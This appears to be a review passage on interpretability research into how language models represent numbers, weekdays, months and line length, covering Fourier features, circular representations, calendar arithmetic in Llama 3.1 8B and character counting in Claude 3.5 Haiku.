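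They also report that all eight models share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The difference from random word pieces is better evidence, but it reverses once the comparison includes more than about 250 frequencies.

Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes built from sine waves on numbers in ordinary sentences, including medical and cooking texts. These probes recovered the number with over 90 percent accuracy in most cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on sentences. This poor transfer is a reason for caution in applying the evidence for circles and helices to ordinary text, since most of that evidence comes from bare numbers or sums.

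When a model got a multiplication or division problem wrong, the researchers moved its internal representation towards the sine-wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. It isn't a practical way to fix arithmetic, because the researchers had to know the right answer and chose the best strength of adjustment for each case. But the corrections suggest that later layers can use the pattern.

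### Spikes without separable remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested whether spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 show that a model has sorted numbers by their remainders. Their group includes all four people who wrote the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL. They found the spikes in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. Spikes also appeared without any model, when the team replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training text. People write round numbers such as 50 more often than 49 or 51, and that alone gives the frequencies a regular pattern.

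To see whether embeddings separate the remainders, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T).

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100 percent for perfect classification. For T = 10, a kappa of 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 87 percent.

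They then trained several networks, most with around 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The transformer reached a kappa of 96 for odd and even numbers and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, reached 95 and 78. An LSTM stayed at chance for every remainder, although its spike at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. The raw frequencies also stayed at chance, but that result is less informative than the LSTM's because a frequency is a single value, and a linear classifier could hardly sort ten classes with it.

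A transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, still reached a kappa of 72 for the last digit, so the difference in optimizers does not explain the gap. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's kappa to 85 for odd and even numbers and 39 for the last digit, so some of its failure came from lacking these connections.

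### A one-dimensional example

Fu and colleagues prove that the power at a period can be as large as one likes while no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance. Their construction is easy to follow with the numbers from 0 to 19. Write each one as n = 2m + r, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers, and give it an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = r + Bm.

The power at period 2 is the squared difference between the sum of the even numbers' embeddings and the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings, divided by the number of embeddings. Each odd number's embedding is exactly 1 above that of the even number before it, so over ten pairs the difference is 10 and the power is 10²/20 = 5. B cancels out of the difference, so it doesn't affect the power.

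With B = 0.01, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.09 and the odd numbers between 1 and 1.09, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them perfectly. With B = 1, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2, …, 9 and the odd numbers at 1, 2, 3, …, 10, so the two groups almost completely overlap. The best single threshold classifies 11 of the 20 numbers correctly, or 55 percent. The spike remains, because the power at the neighbouring frequency is only about 1.3.

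The variance between the two group averages is always 0.25, but the variance within each group changes with B and equals 8.25B². The ratio of the first to the second is about 300 when B = 0.01 and 0.03 when B = 1. Fu and colleagues calculated the corresponding ratio for real embeddings, along the direction that best separates the last digits. It was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer, even though the LSTM had the stronger spike.

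The theorem concerns the power at a period, which isn't quite the same as a visible spike. With B = 2, the embedding is n, and the power at period 2 is still 5, but neighbouring frequencies have slightly more power.

Fu and colleagues also state that no linear classifier can beat chance when the power is zero, which is too strong. Zero power means the groups have the same average, but they can still differ in other ways. For example, if three even numbers lie at 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers all lie at 1, both groups average 1, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. This does not affect their main point that a spike isn't enough.

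### What in the text separates the remainders

To find out where the separation comes from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer while removing different kinds of information about numbers. In some runs they changed the numbers in the text, and in others they limited which tokens the model could see together.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
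| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs. They remained even when the last change destroyed every relation between a number and its surroundings, so number frequencies alone can produce them. The separation of remainders depends on the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Karkada and colleagues explain periodic representations by translation symmetry in co-occurrence statistics, but these runs show that some spikes can arise without any informative co-occurrence of numbers.

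The separation also depended on the optimizer. Muon gave better results than the more common AdamW for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but slightly worse ones for Mamba-2, another recurrent design. In the transformer, the spikes and the separation grew smoothly during training, without the sudden change that occurs in grokking.

### Addition with one token or several

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. With both optimizers, the spectrum then had clear spikes, and classification of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 was nearly perfect. When the inputs and answers were all below 1,000, so that every number was a single token, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and random seed, and classification stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run grokked and the other never generalized.

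The way the sums wrap around explains this. In 123,456 + 654,789 = 778,245, the last three digits of the inputs add up to 1,245, so the network must output 245 and carry 1. Predicting the last token is therefore addition modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. The single-token task doesn't favour those periods, because its sums, such as 200 + 300, never wrap around.

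A comparison of tokenizers on six-digit addition also supports this explanation. The spikes and the separation appeared with a tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with one that gave most numbers a single token.

Training on longer numbers can produce spikes without any pretraining on text, which also changes how to interpret earlier work on GPT-2-XL. Zhou and colleagues found no spikes when they trained that model on addition from random weights, and concluded that the spikes came from pretraining, but they used only single-token numbers.

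The number base also affects what a network learns. Training on base-15 addition made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 separable, but training on base 16 produced no useful separation. Fu and colleagues argue that 10 and 15 can be split into factors with no common divisor other than 1, which lets the network solve two smaller problems independently, whereas 16 can't. This explanation is plausible. Column addition wraps around in base 16 too, so wrapping alone does not determine what a network learns.

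### From a spectrum to an algorithm

In the small networks that add modulo 113, a few strong frequencies accompanied a working algorithm. A similar spectrum in another model does not establish that the model has such an algorithm, or even that a linear classifier could tell odd numbers from even ones. Fu and colleagues criticize both Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for drawing conclusions from spectra. The criticism is only partly fair, because both groups also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the models performed. Those interventions support their accounts of how the models add more than the spectra do.

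In large pretrained models, the spikes accompanied separable remainders. In eight models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, kappa was above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, kappa was near chance in most of the models but reached 84 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. Base 10 does not explain that result. These results concern only what a classifier can extract from the embeddings.

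One result suggests that the difference matters for learning. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their pretrained transformers on six- and nine-digit addition, and the one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text whose numbers had been replaced at random. But random replacement also removed everything else the text could teach about numbers, including their size, so the comparison doesn't show that separable remainders caused the faster learning.

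## Weekdays and months in language models

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem. August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12, so the answer is month 2, February. Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and combine the angles. If a language model also places the months on a circle, it might answer calendar questions by rotating around it. Researchers found such circles in language models in 2024. In 2026, others tested whether a model uses them for calendar arithmetic and whether the points between two days mean anything.

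### When a circle counts as one feature

Much research on language models assumes that each concept has its own direction in representation space, so a single number can describe how strongly it is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions. Finding points spread over a plane isn't enough, because two unrelated one-dimensional features would also fill a plane. They therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

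- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are an example.
- **Mixture:** the points come from features that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Real representations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. Mutual information is how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first index and low on the second.

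The parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" is reducible. With one axis for royalty and one for gender, knowing that a word is royal gives no information about its gender, so the mutual information is zero. But with seven evenly spaced points on a circle, one coordinate is enough to identify the day at most rotations, which gives log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If an axis runs through one of the days, the other six form pairs that share a coordinate, but that coordinate still gives about 1.95 bits. A straight line can also pass through at most two of the seven points.

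The test does not specifically detect circles. For example, four seasons spaced equally around a circle would form a square, which is separable for the same reason as the four words.

### Searching for the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. Training penalizes an autoencoder for each direction it uses to describe a representation, so it tends to describe a circle with many directions spread around the plane instead of two axes that it would need for every point. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

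Researchers found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles in GPT-2. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

Among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combined the two indices. Combining the indices differently moved one of the three down to 105th. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these circles by eye, and they plotted the components that showed them most clearly. The indices therefore support the claim that these features are irreducible, but they give little evidence about how common such features are. The researchers found few others they could interpret and did not know why.

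They then gave three models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is", with offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, so GPT-2 can't do the calculations even though it has the circles. Having a circle therefore doesn't predict success on the task it seems suited to. Karkada and colleagues argue that regularities in text can produce such circles, so a model may acquire one without learning calendar arithmetic.

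### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe, like those Levy and Geva used for digits, on the representation of the day or month named in the question. The probe used only the five strongest principal components. The researchers then moved the representation to the point for another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If a model uses the circle, moving Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is" should raise the score for Saturday.

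In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole representation with one from a prompt that named the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, and the evidence was strongest for weekdays. The effect disappeared in later layers because, by layers 15 to 17, the model had copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

In Mistral 7B, the plane found by the autoencoder also changed the score difference between the old and new answers, by 2.01 on average at layer 8, compared with 2.58 for the probe trained at that layer. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the probe had almost none. These results are a useful check because the autoencoder had found its plane without using any calendar problems.

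These interventions are strong evidence that later layers use the circle to identify the day named in the question, but weaker evidence about how those layers compute the answer. To add two days to Monday, a model could rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, or it could identify the day as Monday, look up a number for it and add 2. Moving the starting day on the circle would change the answer in the same way under either method.

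### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B calculates answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and to plain sums. For offsets within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of month questions, 92 percent of weekday questions and 97 percent of hour questions.

They located each piece of information by using training to find a small set of directions that they could swap between prompts. Suppose the model is processing "two months after April" and the researchers swap in the starting month from "six months after October". If the directions hold only the starting month, the answer should change from June to December.

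Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month, day or hour separately from the offset at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, and the calendar answers changed as predicted 93 to 99 percent of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but they could swap the result instead. An important part of the calculation therefore happens in a single block of the network.

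If the model calculated by rotating around the circle of months, the result should be a position on that circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for such a position with the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues. They found the circle at the starting month's token throughout the layers, but could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. They applied the probes to only the five strongest principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle. The stronger evidence comes from moving results between calendar questions and plain sums.

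### Swapping sums and months

Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months and expected the later layers to turn 14 into February. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for each kind of calendar question. For months, it did so about as often as it answered ordinary questions correctly.

Feucht and colleagues also copied in the other direction, from calendar questions to plain sums. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. Over 60 percent of these swaps produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the model may leave it unspecified.

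The intermediate result contains more information than a position on the circle of months could. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would occupy the same point on that circle. Copied into a plain sum, however, they produced different numbers. The evidence therefore supports a calculation in two steps:

1. The model adds the month's number to the offset, so August and six give 14.
2. Later layers convert the sum into a month, so 14 becomes February.

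Some of Llama's errors also fit this account. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63 percent of the swaps from such questions, the copied result still produced the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

Accuracy fell as sums went further past the end of a cycle. The model answered 100 percent of month questions correctly when the sum stayed within the first cycle, 68 percent when it fell in the second, and 31 percent when it fell in the third. A circle has no first month, so rotation should make "four months after November" as easy as "four months after January".

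This drop in accuracy is less conclusive than the swaps. The closely related Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 month problems that Engels and colleagues gave it, although 78 of the problems pass the end of the year. Engels and colleagues worded the prompts differently and considered only month names as possible answers, so the difficulty with passing December may depend partly on how researchers ask and score the question.

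### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons in layer 18 that do the addition. They selected MLP neurons whose output pointed largely into the directions that hold the result, using a threshold they chose by eye, so the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. For plain sums, 28 neurons met the threshold, about 0.2 percent of the MLP. Of these, 16 also met it for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. One other neuron met it for hours but not for plain sums.

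They tested the neurons by switching them off, and then by switching off all the others in the same MLP. The percentages below are accuracies. For calendar questions, the percentages cover offsets within one cycle, and those for the unaltered model differ slightly from the main results.

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
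| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The same few neurons matter for all four tasks, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

The neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which resemble the Fourier features found in number representations. For example, one neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum on a circle of that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrow on the circle of period 5 points to 2, because 22 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. Llama therefore uses circles to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers, and none has a period of 7,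 12 or 24.

To test whether these circles affect the answers, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them using only plain sums, then used the probes to change the sum inside the model as it answered calendar questions. On average, the model's answers moved to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to make the change ten times as large as the circle's natural radius, and it largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January", so the probes' directions do not fully determine the answer.

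Weekdays fit the account less well than months. Results copied from weekday questions into plain sums came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. When the researchers used the probes to set new sums, treating Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results. They suggest this may be because there is no agreed first weekday, but they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. Because they adjusted the numbering after seeing the results, the evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months.

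Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the second step happens, in which the later layers turn 14 into February. The circle at the last token in layers 22 to 25 might take part in the conversion, or it might just be how the model represents the finished answer.

### A smooth path around the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied that later circle in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the representations of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each weekday. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points to make a representation manifold.

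They also analyzed the model's output in the same way, treating the probabilities of the seven days, plus everything else, as a point in another space. These points also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to the days next to its main answer. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the representations matched the output less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

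The correlation for weekdays is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven days give only 21 pairwise distances, and the distances in any two loops with the same order and fairly even spacing would correlate strongly.

Wurgaft and colleagues intervened on the model by replacing its representation with each of 50 points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted gradually through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the path was a straight line through the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 on curved paths and 0.93 on straight ones. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

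They then reversed the procedure and searched for representations that would make the output move smoothly from day to day. The paths they found followed the curve through the representations more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays compared with 0.42 for straight lines, but the match was far from exact.

This is good causal evidence that following the curve works better than following a straight line for changing the model's answer. But the data determine only seven points on the curve, and the fitting procedure fills in the rest. A smooth change in output therefore does not show that the model itself uses the points in between.

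### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the points between the days directly. They fitted the same kind of curve but moved the representation of the weekday token at layer 2. Most of their prompts, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", did not ask for a day. They measured the effects near the end of the network, so the layers in between could act on the change.

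Equal moves around the curve hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it a lot between weekdays, so the output over a full circuit looked like a staircase with seven steps.

To measure this without following a particular path, Gupta and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at layer 2 affect each part of the representation at layer 28. The overall size of the matrix had seven low points around the curve, one at each weekday. These regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that representations from normal inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the spokes as seven separate states.

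The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the curve, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.71 times as sensitive between the days as at the days, but overall it was only 1.12 times as sensitive. The corresponding figures were 6.68 and 1.30 for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2 XL they were 1.34 and 1.01, so it had hardly any spokes beyond a modest effect along the curve.

The pattern could arise simply because the model has to choose between seven words. When the researchers excluded the weekday names from the output, the effect became much smaller but the seven peaks remained. They acknowledge it is still unclear what causes regions of low sensitivity and whether such regions reliably mark normal representations.

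### What could lie between two days

Time of day is the most natural candidate for what the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle of weekdays represent. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that gave a clock time and a day. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were about 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a full day covered one seventh of the circle, 6.3 degrees would equal only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

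They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and examined the hour the model predicted next. Moving Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. They also took a direction that separates "late" from "early" and removed its component along the curve. A change of the same size in the resulting direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that the model represents the time of day outside the weekday circle.

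A point between two days might instead reflect the model's uncertainty about which day is right. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more balanced, the representations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one of the two spokes. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the wording fully favoured one day. The result is clearest for days that are two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups of points were too close to separate cleanly, so the test does not rule out intermediate points there, where they would be most natural.

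For the last test, Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the gaps between the days seemed well filled, because the typical spread for a single weekday was 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 times the radius between neighbouring days.

To find out what caused the spread, they replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven representations. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The earlier words had mostly shifted the representations of all seven days together, without rotating the circle.

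This is convincing evidence that context does not systematically move one day towards the next. But the clusters appear only after subtracting the shared shift, so the gaps between them may not be empty in the representations the model processes. The interpretation assumes that later layers also treat that shift as separate from the day.

### Which findings conflict

The four groups intervened at different places in the network, and this resolves much of the apparent disagreement.

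| Work | Token changed | Layer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Day or month in the question | Early layers | The circle tells the model which day or month the question names |
| Feucht and colleagues | Last token | 18 | The result is an ordinary sum, such as 14 |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Last token | 28 | Moving along the curve changes the answer smoothly |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weekday in the sentence | 2 | Moving along the curve changes the output in steps |

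A model can represent August on a circle and add six to it elsewhere, so the interventions of Engels and colleagues are compatible with base-10 addition. Their broader claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks is harder to maintain for Llama 3.1 8B, which does the addition in a different set of directions. The swapping results conflict directly with the hypothesis that this model finds the answer by rotating around a circle of twelve months.

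The smooth steering at layer 28 is also compatible with base-10 addition, since by then the model has converted the sum into a day or month. All twelve people who wrote *Arithmetic in the Wild* also worked on the steering study.

Gupta and colleagues repeated their sensitivity measurements on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues and found steps at layer 2 but a smooth change at layer 28. They explain that the few layers left after layer 28 turn a representation into output scores fairly directly, whereas a change at layer 2 passes through many more layers that can amplify or suppress it. The measurements therefore agree, and the disagreement is over whether the curve between two days represents anything. The tests of time and uncertainty are evidence against a continuous circle. These tests also undermine Engels and colleagues' continuous interpretation of their early and late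 weekdays, although the small shifts are real.

Seven separate states can still form an irreducible feature, because the definition does not require a feature to be continuous. The result may be specific to weekdays, which have only seven names. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

All this evidence comes from five models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, and two are closely related versions of Llama. Gupta and colleagues checked the regions of low sensitivity in three models, but report their tests of time, uncertainty and web text only for Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for base-10 addition in calendar questions also comes only from Llama 3.1 8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work the same way. They tested only questions that count forwards, so it is unknown whether the same neurons help with counting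 backwards, such as finding the month four months before July.

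## How a language model tracks the length of a line

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle but does its calendar arithmetic in other directions. Geometry seems to play a larger part when a model determines where to break a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic.

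### The task

Emails, source code, court rulings and many other documents in a model's training data have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, the model must predict the newlines. People can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which give neither the length of each token nor the width of the page.

One prompt in the study has lines of at most 50 characters, and its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", takes 9 including the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model therefore needs the number of characters so far, the width of earlier lines, and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

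Tracking line length is less artificial than modular addition because models learn it from ordinary text and it depends on predicting the next word. But it shares an advantage of algorithmic tasks, which is that researchers can calculate the correct character count at every token. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

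### A curve for the character count

After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last newline almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). This shows that the count can be read along one direction, but not that the counts lie on a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 representations for each count from 1 to 150, they needed six principal components to capture 95 percent of the variance. The averages form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the other three.

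The researchers had first noticed the character count through sparse features, which they found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features tracked the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Most counts activated two features, and the ten together were enough to reconstruct the curve closely.

The count is approximate. Probes trained to choose the exact count from 150 possibilities had a typical error of about 5 characters.

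### Why the curve bends

If the model represented counts as points on a straight line, as with numbers in arithmetic, a little noise could turn one count into the next. Larger steps between counts would prevent this but make the vectors for high counts very long. The model's layers also rescale their inputs to a standard length, which preserves only their directions. The directions of points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, so with 150 counts, neighbouring ones would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. Giving every count its own dimension would separate them well but use 150 dimensions.

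A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. As a simple illustration, let θ increase by 1.2 degrees with each character, and place each count at

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 10θ, sin 10θ)/√2.

The first two coordinates make half a turn over 150 characters, and the other two make five full turns. Every point is still at distance 1 from the origin, but neighbouring counts are 0.149 apart, compared with 0.021 on a plain half circle of radius 1. Counts 30 characters apart have the same last two coordinates but differ in the first two.

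The drawback of the extra turns is that, in this example, counts 30 apart are more alike than counts 15 apart. Haiku's representations have a fainter version of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, their similarity falls and then partly recovers.

Extra dimensions also make it easier to compare two counts. On a line, the dot product of a count and a width is essentially their product, which keeps growing instead of peaking where they match. In two or more dimensions, a matrix can rotate one curve so that the dot product peaks at a chosen difference. Gurnee and colleagues support the argument about resolution with geometry and simulations, but they did not train a model that had to represent counts on a straight line to see how much worse it would do.

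### How attention heads build the count

The model starts with the length of each token, which its embeddings already encode. Five attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) turn these lengths into a rough estimate of the line's length by dividing their attention between the last newline and recent tokens.

For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the newline and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output indicates about 40, because the line must by then contain about eight tokens of roughly five characters each. The head then lowers the estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different points in the line.

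The output of each layer-0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from layer 1, which refine the first estimate, raises this to 0.97 with 11 heads. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention had four times as much effect on the count.

### Comparing the count with the width

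Each newline token carries a similar curved representation of the width of the line it ends. An attention head computes how much the current token attends to an earlier one by multiplying their representations by separate learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results.

In the attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other. Before the rotation, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for an equal width, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the rotation, the vector for a count is almost parallel to the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

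A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space reliably. One, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads have different offsets, so their outputs change most over different ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve on which the possible values are evenly spaced, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others, because one head could not produce the necessary curvature.

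### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. If we treat them as two coordinates, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4). The diagonal where the coordinates are equal separates words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues found a flat boundary of this kind from averaged representations and applied it to real data. It ranked a randomly chosen newline position above a randomly chosen position without one 91 percent of the time. They attribute the errors partly to the boundary using only three dimensions and partly to Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. Their averages used the actual next word rather than the model's guess. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

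### Testing the account

Removing the directions that hold the character count strongly affected Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a newline. The researchers also changed the model's count on the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average representation for the true count and adding the average for another. Doing this within six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the model's estimate of the remaining space, within the two dimensions that hold it, also affected the newline prediction.

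These replacements are strong causal evidence, though they cover only one prompt. They are also part of a more complete explanation than the weekday interventions, because the weights of the boundary heads show the comparison itself. The weekday interventions left open how later layers used the circle.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where a line count might need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The most disruptive strings came mainly from code, and those that drew more attention from the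 heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

### What is shared with modular addition

Small networks that add modulo 113 choose an answer by comparing angles, and boundary heads also compare two quantities by rotating them into alignment. The count curve has periodic components too. Fourier features explain at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

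But line length doesn't wrap around as modular arithmetic does. A count of 150 is far from a count of 1, so the curve for line length has two ends. The curve also has lower resolution at higher counts, which waves of fixed period don't capture. A modular addition network must produce the exact answer, whereas Haiku only has to determine whether a word fits, so a small counting error matters only near the end of a line.

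Researchers also found the two mechanisms in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They doubt they could have explained the mechanism clearly without the sparse features. They describe their work as an existence proof rather than a general method, and expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts that are harder to express as a known variable. They also did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose line width varies.

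### Looking for the curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in models from the Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, though the evidence is purely correlational. Size did not determine which models could do the task. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent of newlines correctly, compared with 19.7 percent for the much larger GPT-2-XL, a gap T-Tech attributes to training data. In most of the models, three principal components captured over 90 percent of the variance, whereas in Haiku six captured 95 percent. In three of the stronger models, the curve made one turn about every 155 characters. Every line was wrapped at 150 characters, so the period may reflect the range of counts in the test rather than a property of the models.

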